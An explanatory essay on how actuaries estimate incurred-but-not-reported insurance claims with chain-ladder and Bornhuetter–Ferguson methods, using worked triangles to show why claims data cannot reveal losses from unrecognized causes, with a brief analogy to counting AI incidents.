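# Why statistical estimates of unreported insurance claims miss losses from unrecognized causes, and what follows for AI risk

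## What are unreported claims, and why must insurers estimate them?

Incurred but not reported (IBNR) is the estimated cost to an insurer of harm that has already happened but does not yet appear in its claim records. A patient whose surgeon made a mistake in December may not complain until the following summer, but the surgeon's insurer may be liable from December on, so its accounts for that year have to allow for the cost. Actuaries, who do the statistics of insurance, estimate IBNR mostly by studying how past claims came in over time. This works tolerably well for harms that people already claim for, but it includes nothing for a harm whose cause nobody has yet recognized. Estimates of AI risk based on counts of recorded incidents have a similar gap, because an incident is counted only after somebody recognizes it as one.

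A manufacturer knows roughly what its goods cost by the time it sells them. *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques* (Friedland, 2010), a textbook for trainee actuaries, explains that an insurer may wait years, sometimes decades, to learn what its policies cost. It has to publish accounts and set prices before then. If it underestimates what it owes on old policies, those policies look more profitable than they were. The insurer may then cut its prices and attract customers on whom it will lose money. By the 1960s New York law required insurers to hold reserves (money set aside for claims) against losses "whether reported or unreported". In the American industry data that Friedland cites, staff estimates on known claims came to less than half of all unpaid claims, and actuaries had to estimate the rest.

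### Why an old policy can still pay

Liability insurance pays when the policyholder has injured someone else or damaged their property. The most common form in the United States is still "occurrence" cover, according to TransRe's *The U.S. Casualty Market 2025 Update* (2025). An occurrence policy covers harm that takes place while it is in force, whenever the claim arrives. IRMI's *Claims-Made Policies*, a guide for insurance buyers, gives the example of a building contractor whose work injures somebody during the policy year. The injured person sues three years after the policy has expired, and the expired policy pays rather than the one the contractor holds at the time of the lawsuit. The gap can be longer than three years. Anderson Kill's *Historic Insurance*, a law firm's note to policyholders, advises companies to look for policies that are decades old.

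When harm is gradual, it can be hard to say in which year it happened. The Latent Claims Working Party (1990), which reported to a convention of British actuaries, set out the competing legal theories. A court may choose the year in which a doctor could first have diagnosed the disease, all the years of exposure to the hazard, or the years in which the injury was actually under way. In a well-known American decision of 1981, the court let the policyholder claim on any policy in force between first exposure and the appearance of the disease. One illness discovered late can therefore affect policies from many earlier years.

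A "claims-made" policy, by contrast, pays if someone first makes the claim during the policy period, provided the harm happened after a "retroactive date" named in the policy. St. Paul Fire and Marine, the largest American insurer of doctors against malpractice suits, moved its whole medical liability business to this form in 1975, according to McManus's review of *Rating Claims-Made Insurance Policies*. Marker and Mohl's paper says the company switched because malpractice costs were rising so fast that a wrong guess about IBNR could have endangered the entire company. In their worked example, an insurer that has sold occurrence policies for five years needs an IBNR reserve of $2,400, while one that has sold claims-made policies to the same customers needs none.

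The unreported harm remains, but its cost has moved to whichever policy is in force when the claim comes, or to the policyholder if there is none. A doctor who retires can buy "tail" cover for claims still to come, in which case the insurer again faces a long wait for claims.

### One claim from accident to settlement

Friedland uses an invented motor claim as an example. The accident happened on 15 November 2008, so the claim belongs to accident year 2008, the year the harm occurred, no matter when the insurer pays it. The insurer heard of the accident on 20 February 2009. The time between a harm and its entry in the records is called the reporting delay, and here it was about three months.

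When the claim was reported, a member of the claims staff set a reserve of $15,000, an estimate of what the insurer would still have to pay on this one known claim. By September 2009 the insurer had paid $2,000 and raised the reserve to $30,000. It closed the case in March 2010 after paying a total of $26,000, but reopened it ten months later. By the time it closed the case for good in March 2012, it had paid $49,000. The ultimate loss for accident year 2008 is the sum of the final totals for every claim from that year, which nobody knows until the last claim is settled.

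At the end of 2008 the insurer had no record of this claim, so the whole $49,000 was IBNR in the narrow sense, which actuaries call "pure" IBNR. A year later the claim was on file at $32,000 and had another $17,000 to grow. Growth on claims already reported is called "incurred but not enough reported". From here on, IBNR usually has the broad sense that Friedland uses, which includes both. The difference matters for causes that nobody has recognized, because their cost is entirely pure IBNR. Claims handlers have no file on which they could raise the estimate.

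Insurers also track exposure, the amount of activity that could cause losses. It may be the number of vehicles for motor insurance, the payroll for workplace injuries, or the number of occupied beds for a hospital. Exposure is useful because insurers can measure it before anyone makes a claim.

### How to read a claims triangle

Actuaries arrange claims to date in a table with accident years as rows and age, measured from the start of the accident year, as columns. Because recent years have had less time to develop, the filled cells form a triangle. This one, from Friedland, covers an invented insurer that opened in 2005. Each cell holds payments so far plus reserves on known claims, in dollars.

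| Claims from | At 12 months | At 24 months | At 36 months | At 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident year 2005 | 1,500 | 2,420 | 2,720 | 3,020 |
| Accident year 2006 | 1,150 | 1,840 | 2,070 | |
| Accident year 2007 | 1,650 | 2,640 | | |
| Accident year 2008 | 1,740 | | | |

Each row follows one accident year as it ages, and each column compares different accident years at the same age. The figures on each diagonal, from lower left to upper right, are from the same date. For example, 1,740, 2,640, 2,070 and 3,020 are all as of the end of 2008. A change that affects every accident year at once, such as a burst of inflation, therefore appears along a diagonal, and actuaries call it a calendar-year effect. The two standard methods, chain ladder and Bornhuetter–Ferguson, estimate the future figures that belong in the empty lower-right corner.

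The triangle is built from fifteen individual claims. The total for accident year 2005 grew by $920 in its second year. The three claims already on file fell by a combined $80, while a fourth, from an accident in October 2005, reached the insurer only in May 2006 and added $1,000. The triangle shows only the net $920, so an actuary who wants to separate pure IBNR from growth on known claims needs more than the triangle.

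Claim number fifteen is missing because the insurer did not hear of the October 2008 accident until February 2009, after the date of the last diagonal. The figure of 1,740 does not show that a claim is missing. An actuary would still expect it to be incomplete, because the figure for each of the three earlier accident years grew by about 60 per cent between 12 and 24 months. The allowance for the missing claim is based entirely on how earlier claims developed.

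### What happens during the delay

Swiss Re's *Late claims reserves in reinsurance* mentions reporting delays of forty years or more for diseases caused by asbestos. Such delays need more explanation than a three-month wait after a car accident. It helps to split the delay into the time from harm to symptom, from symptom to recognized cause, and from recognized cause to claim.

The drug DES, a synthetic estrogen, shows how far apart these stages can be. American regulators approved it in 1947 for preventing miscarriage. Some of the harm it did was to children in the womb, and might not show for many years. Before 1971, a young woman who developed a rare cancer had nobody to claim against, because the possible link with a drug her mother had taken had not yet come to light. An insurer checking its records in 1970 would have found no sign of the harm or of the claims to come. Lawsuits followed,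 and by the time of the Working Party's report they involved almost 150 defendants.

People can also know the cause for years before they claim. In Britain, a government booklet on noise at work and a change in the time limits for lawsuits opened the way for deafness claims in 1963. The first successful claim came in 1971, but large numbers of claims didn't follow until the late 1970s, and their pace depended partly on how many cases the trade unions could handle. Swiss Re notes that an injured person may also lack the means to pursue a case at first.

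The delays at these stages follow different statistical patterns. People vary in how soon they show damage and how soon they see a lawyer, so over thousands of cases these delays can form a fairly regular pattern. But nearly everyone learns of a cause at about the same time, so claims can rise suddenly. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device sold from the late 1960s, had injured women for years before television programs began to warn of it, and then, the Working Party writes, claims "began to flood in". British insurers received about 150 claims in 1984 for vibration white finger, a disease of the hands caused by using drills and similar tools, and 10,000 in 1988. The disease can hardly have become more than sixty times as common in four years, so the increase came mostly from more of the people who had it making claims.

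### How an estimate of IBNR goes wrong

Some error is due to chance. Even if the actuary uses the right method and the pattern of past claims holds, the number of accidents and the size of the awards will differ a little from what the actuary expected. Swiss Re notes that modern methods can put a range around the estimate to allow for this.

The pattern of familiar claims may also change. Courts may award larger sums, or an insurer may reorganize its claims department and fall behind with the paperwork. In Marker and Mohl's example, each year a further $20 of claims slips from each reporting year into the next. The insurer then needs $2,600 instead of $2,400, and is $200 short if it has relied on the old pattern. Swiss Re warns that when such a change goes undetected, a method that depends on the old pattern cannot be trusted to give "even an approximation to the correct answer". Insurers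 do have a chance to detect these changes, because they can compare incoming claims with earlier ones.

Insurers cannot make that comparison for an unrecognized cause, meaning a source of loss that is already doing insured harm but that nobody yet treats as grounds for a claim. Even if every familiar claim arrives on time and settles for the expected amount, the estimate will be too low by the full cost of the hidden harm. The trade magazine Carrier Management (2020) reports that insurers are often slow to react to emerging problems because the costs have yet to show up in their loss data.

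Actuaries also use the term "latent claims", which has a slightly different meaning. *The Current Latent Claims Landscape*, by Oswald and Thomas, quotes a definition based on what the insurer was unaware of when it wrote the policy. The Working Party's definition similarly requires that nobody anticipated the claims at that point, and adds an average delay of more than five years. An estimate of IBNR depends instead on what is known on the day it is made. Noise was a recognized cause of deafness claims in Britain by 1980, so an actuary could try to estimate the claims still to come, even though the insurers who sold the policies decades earlier had not foreseen them.

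Recognition of a cause can also be gradual. Hepner-Brafman and Martini (2024), of the reinsurer TransRe, sort late claims into unknown, emerging and emerged. A cause may stay in the emerging group for years while scientists and courts argue about it. A cause that is unrecognized in the strict sense belongs in the unknown group.

### Hidden harm and imagined events

An unrecognized cause is different from a disaster that people have thought of but that has never happened. The Working Party's 1990 report mentions both. Its members considered whether AIDS would be the next great source of latent claims and thought it unlikely, partly because doctors watched recipients of infected blood so closely that any delay would be short. They then wondered, not very seriously, whether an enterprising lawyer might sue the drug industry for failing to find a cure. They could have put a rough probability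 and cost on this imagined lawsuit, but no insurer owed anything for it. The members also warned that there would always be sources of late claims "as yet unforeseen". Some of those may already have been injuring people in 1990, but the members could not have named them.

A reserve for IBNR covers only harm that occurred by the date of the accounts. In Friedland's example, an accident on 30 December 2008 belongs in the estimate for the end of that year even if nobody has reported it, while an accident on 5 January 2009 does not, though the same policy covers both. The reserve therefore excludes an earthquake that has not struck, but in principle it should already include harm that an unrecognized cause has done by that date.

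British insurance regulators use a wider term, "events not in data", for any possible event missing from the historical record, whether or not anyone has thought of it. Such an event could be an earthquake or a loss from an unrecognized cause, but the two need different remedies. Before an earthquake, an insurer can raise its prices, buy reinsurance or exclude earthquakes from next year's policies. Excluding a harmful product from next year's policies does not reduce what the insurer owes under occurrence policies it sold during the twenty years people have already been using the product.

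## How do the two standard methods turn past claims into an estimate?

Chain ladder and Bornhuetter–Ferguson both begin with the claims triangle. In chain ladder, an actuary multiplies each accident year's claims to date by how much earlier years' claims grew from the same age onward. In Bornhuetter–Ferguson, the actuary picks an expected loss, which is an estimate of the year's total cost made without using that year's claims, then sets aside the share of it that should still be unreported. Bornhuetter and Ferguson described the second method in *The Actuary and IBNR* in 1972, with an invented example small enough to work by hand using either method.

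### Chain ladder on six accident years

The example covers accident years 1966 to 1971 as they stood at the end of 1971. The figures are payments plus reserves on known claims, in thousands of dollars. The first report is at the end of the accident year, and later reports follow each year.

| Accident year | First report | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 2,500 | 3,650 | 4,200 | 4,325 | 4,335 | 4,330 |
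| 1967 | 2,150 | 3,225 | 3,775 | 3,965 | 3,960 | |
| 1968 | 3,250 | 4,500 | 5,050 | 5,150 | | |
| 1969 | 3,700 | 5,200 | 5,775 | | | |
| 1970 | 3,300 | 4,800 | | | | |
| 1971 | 4,250 | | | | | |

The calculation starts with the growth from one report to the next. The figure for accident year 1970 grew from 3,300 to 4,800, a development factor of 1.455. The previous four accident years had factors of 1.460, 1.500, 1.385 and 1.405 over the same interval.

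The actuary then averages these factors. Bornhuetter and Ferguson took the latest three years and divided their combined claims at the second report (14,500) by their combined claims at the first (10,250), which gives 1.415. This average gives more weight to years with more claims. The same calculation gives 1.130 for the next interval and 1.032 for the one after that. From the fourth report on, claims hardly change, so the remaining factors are 1.000.

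Multiplying the factors for an accident year's remaining intervals gives its "factor to ultimate", written f. Accident year 1971 has all three intervals remaining, so its f is 1.415 × 1.130 × 1.032 = 1.650. Accident year 1970 has completed the first interval, so its f is 1.130 × 1.032 = 1.166.

The last step is to multiply the claims on file by f. For 1971, this gives $4.25 million × 1.650, or about $7.01 million. Subtracting the $4.25 million already reported leaves an IBNR of about $2.76 million. The factor also implies a reporting pattern. If claims will grow to 1.650 times their present size, then 1/1.650, or 0.606, of the total has been reported and 0.394 is still to come.

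The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the averages takes judgment. Friedland lists simple averages, weighted averages, averages that leave out the highest and lowest values, and geometric means, each over as many years as the actuary thinks relevant. Including more years makes an average steadier but slower to reflect a recent change. Actuaries looking at the same data typically select different factors, though this matters little in a regular triangle. In Friedland's data for the American motor insurance industry, for example, the averages for the first interval are all close to 1.16 or 1.17.

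The choice of average matters a great deal when the data are erratic. Mack (1993), in *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, used general liability reinsurance claims in which one accident year grew fortyfold in its second year and another by only 65 per cent. In this ten-year triangle, the factors for the first interval have a weighted average of 3.0 and a simple average of 8.2. The latest accident year had about $2.1 million on file. The weighted average puts its ultimate loss at $18 million, and using the simple average for that interval alone would raise it to about $50 million.

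A change in office procedure can distort even a sensible average. Cooper, in a published discussion of *The Actuary and IBNR*, described an insurer that moved all its claims to a new computer file. The changeover left more than twice the usual backlog at year-end, and those claims later entered the records as if they had been reported late. Two years later, an actuary who relied on the three-year average would have set the IBNR several million dollars too high. Cooper knew about the backlog and could correct for it.

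### Mack's three assumptions

Many actuaries liked chain ladder because it seemed to work with almost no assumptions. Mack, who worked at the reinsurer Munich Re, showed that this impression was wrong by asking what would have to be true for the calculation to make sense. Write C(i, k) for the claims to date of accident year i at age k, and f(k) for the true development factor from age k to age k + 1. The central assumption is then

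E[ C(i, k+1) | C(i, 1), …, C(i, k) ] = f(k) × C(i, k)

The left side is the expected claims figure one year from now, given the accident year's history so far. The equation assumes that expected growth is proportional to claims to date, so a year with twice as many claims on file should also have twice as much still to come. It also assumes that the same factors hold for every accident year, since f(k) has no i in it.

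The third assumption is that accident years are independent: the set { C(i, 1), C(i, 2), … } is independent of { C(j, 1), C(j, 2), … } whenever i and j are different years. In a companion paper, *Distribution-Free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1993), Mack proved that when these assumptions hold, the chain-ladder estimate is unbiased, meaning it is neither too high nor too low on average. He also derived a margin of error by adding an assumption about how much claims vary.

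Any of the three can fail in practice. Mack plotted the reinsurance data and found that growth in the first interval was not proportional to claims on file. Chain ladder would probably underestimate claims for a year that started below $2 million and overestimate them for one that started above $4 million. Proportional growth also implies that a year that has just grown unusually fast should grow at the normal rate next. But if it grew fast only because some claims arrived early, fewer are left to come, and growth should be slower than normal. Mack advises against using chain ladder on business where high growth factors tend to precede low ones.

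The factors change from one accident year to the next when the mix of business shifts. Bornhuetter and Ferguson describe an insurer that keeps personal and commercial motor claims in one triangle. Commercial claims develop more slowly. If personal business grows by 5 per cent a year and commercial by 25 per cent, each new accident year has a larger commercial share than the last, so the average factors from earlier years are too low for it.

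Calendar-year effects, such as Cooper's backlog, break the assumption of independence. Mack provides statistical tests for these effects and for the link between successive factors, but a small triangle may contain too few figures to tell a real pattern from chance.

Chain ladder also fails when nobody has yet reported a claim from the latest accident year. It then gives an ultimate loss of zero, because any factor times zero is zero. Mack remarks that this obviously makes no sense. A small insurer of rare but expensive accidents may well have received no claims by December, but it still needs a reserve.

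### The Bornhuetter–Ferguson formula

Bornhuetter and Ferguson's answer was to apply the unreported share to an expected loss:

IBNR = expected loss × (1 − 1/f)

In their example, the insurer earned premiums of $8.0 million in 1971 after commission. They took 95 per cent of that, $7.6 million, as the expected loss. Multiplying that by the unreported share, 0.394, gives an IBNR of $2.994 million. The next table compares the two methods, in thousands of dollars, for the years that still had claims to come.

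| Accident year | Claims to date | Factor to ultimate | Expected loss | Chain-ladder IBNR | Bornhuetter–Ferguson IBNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 5,775 | 1.032 | 6,650 | 185 | 206 |
| 1970 | 4,800 | 1.166 | 7,125 | 797 | 1,012 |
| 1971 | 4,250 | 1.650 | 7,600 | 2,763 | 2,994 |
| All three | | | | 3,745 | 4,212 |

Both methods use the same factors, so the $231,000 gap between their estimates for 1971 comes from how they treat the claims already reported. If the year were going to cost $7.6 million and 0.606 of that had been reported, reported claims would total $4.606 million. They totalled only $4.25 million, a shortfall of $356,000. Chain ladder estimates IBNR as 65 per cent of reported claims, so the shortfall lowers its estimate by 65 per cent of $356,000, or $231,000. Bornhuetter–Ferguson does not use reported claims in its formula for IBNR, so the shortfall does not lower its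 estimate.

Conversely, if one more claim of $500,000 had reached the insurer on the last day of 1971, the chain-ladder IBNR would have risen by $325,000, as though that claim were a sign of others on the way. The Bornhuetter–Ferguson IBNR would not have changed.

A third method holds the expected loss fixed and subtracts the losses reported so far. For 1971, that gives an IBNR of $7.6 million − $4.25 million = $3.35 million. Under this method, an extra $500,000 claim lowers the IBNR by $500,000. Robbin's *A Bayesian Credibility Formula for IBNR Counts* compares the three formulas for claim counts. Chain ladder suits business in which claims arrive in a stable pattern, because the claims reported so far then predict the total well. Simple subtraction is better when claims arrive erratically but the total is easy to predict. Bornhuetter–Ferguson falls between the two, because the year's early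 claims neither raise nor lower its IBNR.

### Choosing the expected loss

Bornhuetter and Ferguson preferred expected losses when the data were very thin, because the presence or absence of a few large claims could otherwise dominate the reserve. They also recommended using expected losses for new kinds of insurance and for unusual kinds with long delays. They suggested that it was most prudent to use expected losses whenever in doubt, because the actuary needs them if the business is volatile, and both methods should give about the same answer if it is stable.

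The insurer must still estimate the expected loss. If its claims reliably come to 60 per cent of premiums, it should use 60 per cent. When the ratio is hard to predict, Bornhuetter and Ferguson advised choosing a high one because "it is better to err on the conservative side". They added that the reserve should not be so high that it causes trouble with the tax authorities, and that in rare cases a ratio above 100 per cent might be right.

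Their own figure of 95 per cent looks cautious. It is the share of the premium left after commission and a 5 per cent allowance for overheads, so using it assumes that the insurer will break even. Claims from the three oldest years in the example came to about 87, 72 and 86 per cent of premiums. With a ratio of 86 per cent, the formula gives an IBNR of $2.71 million for 1971, slightly less than chain ladder. The reserve in the published example is therefore higher because it uses a ratio of 95 per cent, and the formula has no built-in tendency to produce larger reserves.

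Cooper had a more general worry about using premiums. Insurers had made good profits in the previous two years, and by 1973 competition was pushing prices down. The same customers might pay much less than in 1972 without having correspondingly fewer accidents. An expected loss set as a fixed percentage of premiums would then fall when it should not. Cooper accepted that there is no alternative where data are scarce, but asked whether insurers wanted their reserves to rise and fall with the price cycle.

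Actuaries still have wide discretion in choosing the ratio. The *Bornhuetter-Ferguson Initial Expected Loss Ratio Working Party Paper*, from the Casualty Actuarial Society, the professional body for American actuaries in this field, reports that the criteria for this choice vary greatly.

### A weighted average of two answers

The two methods are more closely related than they look. Let C be claims to date and L the expected loss. The Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate of the ultimate loss is what has been reported plus the IBNR:

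ultimate = C + (1 − 1/f) × L

Since C is the same as (1/f) × (f × C), and f × C is the chain-ladder ultimate, this becomes

ultimate = (1/f) × chain-ladder ultimate + (1 − 1/f) × expected loss

The weight on chain ladder is 1/f, the share of claims already reported. For 1971 the calculation is 0.606 × $7.01 million + 0.394 × $7.6 million = $7.24 million. The weight on chain ladder is 0.858 for 1970 and 0.969 for 1969. As an accident year matures, the weight on the expected loss falls toward zero and the two methods' estimates converge.

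*Credible Claims Reserves* (Mack, 2000) used this relationship to work out which method should have the smaller error. Bornhuetter–Ferguson is better while the share of claims that has come in is below a threshold, and chain ladder is better above it. The threshold is higher when claims come in erratically and lower when the total cost is hard to predict in advance. Mack notes that some companies switch methods when half the claims are in. In his example of a volatile portfolio, the threshold is about 35 per cent, so chain ladder is already slightly better at the halfway point.

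In 1976 the actuary Gunnar Benktander proposed a compromise between the two methods. It amounts to running the Bornhuetter–Ferguson formula twice, using the first answer as the expected loss in the second round. For 1971, replacing $7.6 million with $7.24 million gives an IBNR of $2.85 million. Further rounds would bring the figure steadily closer to the chain-ladder answer. Mack found that Benktander's method had the smallest error of the three over a wide range of realistic conditions.

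All these variations change how much weight the actuary gives to the year's own claims versus a figure chosen beforehand, but they add no new information. The growth factors still come from earlier accident years, and the expected loss usually comes from premiums and past experience.

### The tail factor

A triangle shows growth only up to the age of its oldest accident year. If claims are still growing at that age, the actuary needs a tail factor to project them to their final value. In the 1972 example, claims have stopped growing by the fourth report, so the tail factor is in effect 1.000. For other kinds of insurance, the data end long before claims stop growing. American insurers commonly estimate reserves for workplace injuries from ten years of data, although Boor points out in *Estimating Tail Development Factors* that some of the claims may take fifty years to close.

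A small increase in the tail factor has a large effect on the reserve because the factor multiplies every accident year. In the 1972 example, raising it from 1.00 to 1.05 would add 5 per cent to the chain-ladder ultimate of all six years, including the three that previously needed no IBNR. The reserve of $3.745 million would grow by about $1.6 million.

*Generalized Log-Normal Chain-Ladder* (Kuang and Nielsen, 2018) reproduces a triangle from the insurer XL Group that shows how much claims can grow after ten years. The triangle covers American casualty insurance, which is mostly liability cover. Claims from accident year 1997 had reached $446 million by the end of their tenth year and $509 million by the end of their twentieth, an increase of 14 per cent. Claims from accident year 1998 seemed closer to complete because they grew by only 3.5 per cent in their tenth year, but they grew by another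 19 per cent over the next nine years.

Actuaries have many ways to choose a tail factor. In the 1960s Martin Bondy suggested repeating the last factor in the triangle, which would have given 1.035 for accident year 1998. Others fit a curve to the observed factors and extend it, or borrow a figure from the rest of the industry. In *The Estimation of Loss Development Tail Factors*, Herman, Shapland and colleagues (2013) applied eleven variants to a single ten-year payment history. The tail factors ranged from 1.025 to 1.137, so the highest estimate of growth still to come was more than five times the lowest.

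Extending a smooth curve can produce a badly wrong estimate even for a familiar kind of claim. Herman and colleagues cite medical payments to permanently disabled workers in Oregon. Curves fitted to years 10 to 15 implied that total payments would be growing by no more than 0.6 per cent a year by year 27. Instead, they grew by 1.5 to 3.3 per cent a year from then until year 38, because medical prices rose faster than deaths closed claims.

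Chain ladder is weak near the end of the triangle for a related reason. The last development factor comes from a single accident year, and the one before it from two. Mack lists this among the method's well-known faults, along with its dependence on whatever figure is first reported for the newest accident year.

### Why actuaries still use them

When Bornhuetter and Ferguson wrote their paper, they complained that practice had barely changed since 1934, when Thomas Tarbell published a formula that scaled the previous year's late claims up or down with the volume of recent ones. Their own method has now lasted longer than Tarbell's had then. According to Actuarial Review, chain ladder ranked first among methods for estimating reserves and Bornhuetter–Ferguson second in the ASTIN working party's 2016 survey of 42 countries. The Actuaries Institute's *Insights From the 2024 Survey of General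 Insurance Reserving Practices in Australia* (2025) reports the same order from a June 2024 survey of only 29 actuaries. They used Bornhuetter–Ferguson mainly for rare and expensive claims, where chain ladder has the least data to draw on.

In much of insurance, claims grow in a regular pattern. In five successive accident years of Friedland's motor data, claims grew by between 5.5 and 6.2 per cent in their third year. With a pattern that steady, an actuary can estimate late claims closely without knowing anything about the individual accidents. Where the pattern is less steady, the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method keeps one freak claim from distorting the reserve.

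The methods are also easy to understand. Most of the Australian actuaries were satisfied with what they used. They said the methods performed adequately and were easy to use, and that they could explain the results and adjust them by judgment. Their complaints were mostly about spreadsheets. In Britain, MLRWP's *2020 Surveys of the use of ML in reserving* found near-universal enthusiasm for machine learning among reserving actuaries, six years after an earlier survey had found very little interest in new methods.

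Mack defended simple methods, arguing that users can know exactly how they work and where they are weak, and can explain them to non-actuaries. Mack also wanted someone who knew the business to judge every result, even when the triangle had passed all the statistical tests.

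## Why can claims data not reveal a cause that has produced no claims?

An invented insurer is at the end of its sixth year. Familiar claims cost it exactly 100 per accident year, of which 50 arrives in the first year, 30 in the second and 20 in the third. Its customers also use a product that is slowly injuring people, although nobody has noticed. This hidden cause will eventually add 30 to the cost of each of the six accident years, but it has not yet produced any claims. The claims triangle looks like this.

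| Accident year | Age 1 | Age 2 | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 | Age 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | |
| 3 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 100 | | |
| 4 | 50 | 80 | 100 | | | |
| 5 | 50 | 80 | | | | |
| 6 | 50 | | | | | |

The development factors are 1.6 for the first interval, 1.25 for the second and 1 after that. Chain ladder therefore estimates the ultimate loss for accident year 6 as 50 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 100, which leaves an IBNR of 50. Accident year 5 has 80 reported and an IBNR of 20. The method treats the other four years as complete, so the reserve is 70. The insurer will need 250, because the hidden cause adds 180.

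An actuary would have no reason to doubt the figure of 70. The factors are the same in every accident year, so any average of them gives the same result, and Mack's tests would show nothing wrong. A second insurer could have the same familiar claims and no hidden cause. Its triangle would match the first one in every cell, and a reserve of 70 would be exactly right for it. Any formula that works from the triangle must give both insurers the same figure, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. Individual claim files would not help, because those match too.

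### Why a correct expected loss does not fix the reserve

Bornhuetter–Ferguson might seem to avoid this problem, because the actuary chooses the expected loss without looking at the year's own claims. With an expected loss of 100, the method gives the same 70 as chain ladder. If the actuary somehow learned that each accident year would cost 130, they could use that figure instead.

| Accident year | Claims to date | Share still unreported, from the triangle | IBNR with expected loss 100 | IBNR with expected loss 130 | True need |
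|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, each | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.2 | 20 | 26 | 50 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| All six | 530 | | 70 | 91 | 250 |

Using the correct expected loss adds only 21 of the missing 180 to the reserve. For accident year 4, the actuary now expects claims to total 130, of which 100 have been reported, but the formula still gives a reserve of zero because the pattern of familiar claims puts the unreported share at zero from age 3 onward. To reach a reserve of 250 by raising the expected loss alone, the actuary would have to assume about 357 per accident year, and the whole reserve would still be for the two newest years.

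Simple subtraction, which Robbin calls the pegged method, gives the right answer here. Six years at 130 come to 780, and subtracting the 530 on file leaves 250. Bornhuetter and Ferguson remarked that if the ratio of losses to premiums were completely predictable, their methods would all produce the same reserve and subtraction would be enough. That is true only if the reporting pattern is also right. In this example the actuary knows the total exactly, but the three methods give 70, 91 and 250.

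The actuary has to give the hidden cause its own reporting pattern. None of its claims are reported through age 6, so the Bornhuetter–Ferguson formula gives 30 × (1 − 0) = 30 for each accident year, or 180 in total. Adding the 70 for familiar claims gives 250. The actuary could also keep a single triangle and apply a tail factor of 1.3, because 100 has to grow to 130. Both standard methods then give 250.

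No actuary would choose a tail factor of 1.3 after seeing claims stay at 100 for three years. Bondy's rule of repeating the last factor gives 1.000, and so does any sensible curve through the last three factors. The figure of 130 is just as hard to justify from the records, in which every mature year cost 100, so both numbers have to come from outside the records.

### No reports are equally likely at every rate

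The invented insurer's claims are perfectly regular, but the argument also works for claims that arrive at random. Write λ for the rate at which a cause does insured harm, per unit of exposure per year. Write E for the exposure, in policy-years for example, and p for the share of the resulting claims that should have reached the insurer by now. Actuaries often assume that such events follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. If each event has probability p of having reached the insurer, the number of reports is also Poisson, with mean λ × E × p. The probability of seeing no reports at all is then

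P(no reports) = exp(−λ × E × p)

When p is zero, the probability of no claims is 1 for every value of λ. A harmless product would have produced no claims by now, but so would one that injures every customer twice a year, if none of those injuries led to a claim. The absence of claims is therefore not evidence for either. Adding customers does not help, because the expected number of claims is proportional to p and remains zero even over a million policy-years.

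In *Modeling the number of hidden events subject to observation delay*, Crevecoeur, Antonio and Verbelen (2019) use this Poisson model to estimate unreported liability claims. They estimate the number of accidents on each date by dividing the reports received by the probability that a report would have arrived by now. If 40 claims are in and the probability is 0.8, there were probably about 50 accidents. They warn that the estimate becomes less reliable for recent dates, when the probability is close to zero. For the hidden cause, both numbers are zero, so the division has no answer.

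Claims from familiar causes can't reveal a hidden one. *Prediction of Outstanding Liabilities in Non-Life Insurance* proves that under the Poisson model, reported and unreported claims arise from independent processes. If an actuary already knew the claim rate and the reporting delays, the number of claims reported so far would not improve a forecast of the rest. Reported claims are useful because they help the actuary estimate a rate and a delay pattern that the late claims share. The hidden cause has a different rate and delay pattern, which can't be estimated from a thousand motor accidents.

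Bayesian statistics gives the same result. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability for each possible rate before seeing the data. Multiplying each of these by the probability of the data at that rate, then rescaling so they add up to 1, gives the posterior. Here the data have probability 1 at every rate, so the posterior equals the prior. Jewell, in *Predicting IBNYR Events and Delays*, derives a Bayesian forecast of unreported claims and notes that with no observations it is identical to the prior. After six years of record-keeping, the actuary still has only the prior for the hidden cause.

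This result applies to a cause whose claims could not have arrived yet. If an actuary is unsure how quickly a cause would produce claims, their absence carries some information. Suppose the prior is 80 per cent for no hidden cause, 10 per cent for one whose claims arrive within a year or two, and 10 per cent for one whose claims take decades. Six years without a claim practically rule out the fast cause. The other two possibilities keep their relative weights, so their probabilities rise to about 89 and 11 per cent. The actuary then has less reason to worry about hidden causes overall, because their total probability has fallen from 20 to about 11 per cent, but slightly more reason to worry about a slow one.

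### What follows when a small share has surfaced

In practice a few claims often arrive early, so the share p is small but positive. If no claims have arrived, that puts an upper limit on λ × p.

Suppose an insurer has seen no claims from a possible cause in 1,000 exposure-years. Let λ be the number of claims the cause produces per exposure-year, and p the share of those claims that should have been reported by now. If λ × p were 0.003, the insurer would expect 3 reports, and the probability of seeing none would be exp(−3), or about 5 per cent. Seeing none would be even less likely at higher values, so with 95 per cent confidence λ × p is at most about 0.003. The limit on λ itself is about 0.003 divided by p, so it is higher when a smaller share of claims should have been reported by now.

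| Share of claims that would have surfaced | Highest rate consistent with no reports, per exposure-year | Claims that could be outstanding or reported from 1,000 exposure-years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.003 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 30 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 3,000 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

If p, the share of injuries that would have been reported by now, is 1 per cent, customers could already have suffered 300 injuries and the insurer would expect only about three reports. A larger insurer with 100,000 exposure-years and the same p can set a tighter upper limit on the injury rate, 0.003 per exposure-year. But both limits depend on p, and an insurer that has received no claims from a cause has no reporting delays from which to estimate it.

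Fackler (2014), in *Rating without data*, deals with an easier case, a reinsurance contract that has had no losses for seven years. Traditional estimators put its loss frequency at zero, which is no use for setting a price, so Fackler constructs an estimator that gives a figure above zero. If losses on the contract come to light promptly, seven loss-free years limit the frequency to about 0.43 a year, by the same calculation. If only 1 per cent of losses would have come to light, the limit would be 43 a year, which is too high to be of practical use.

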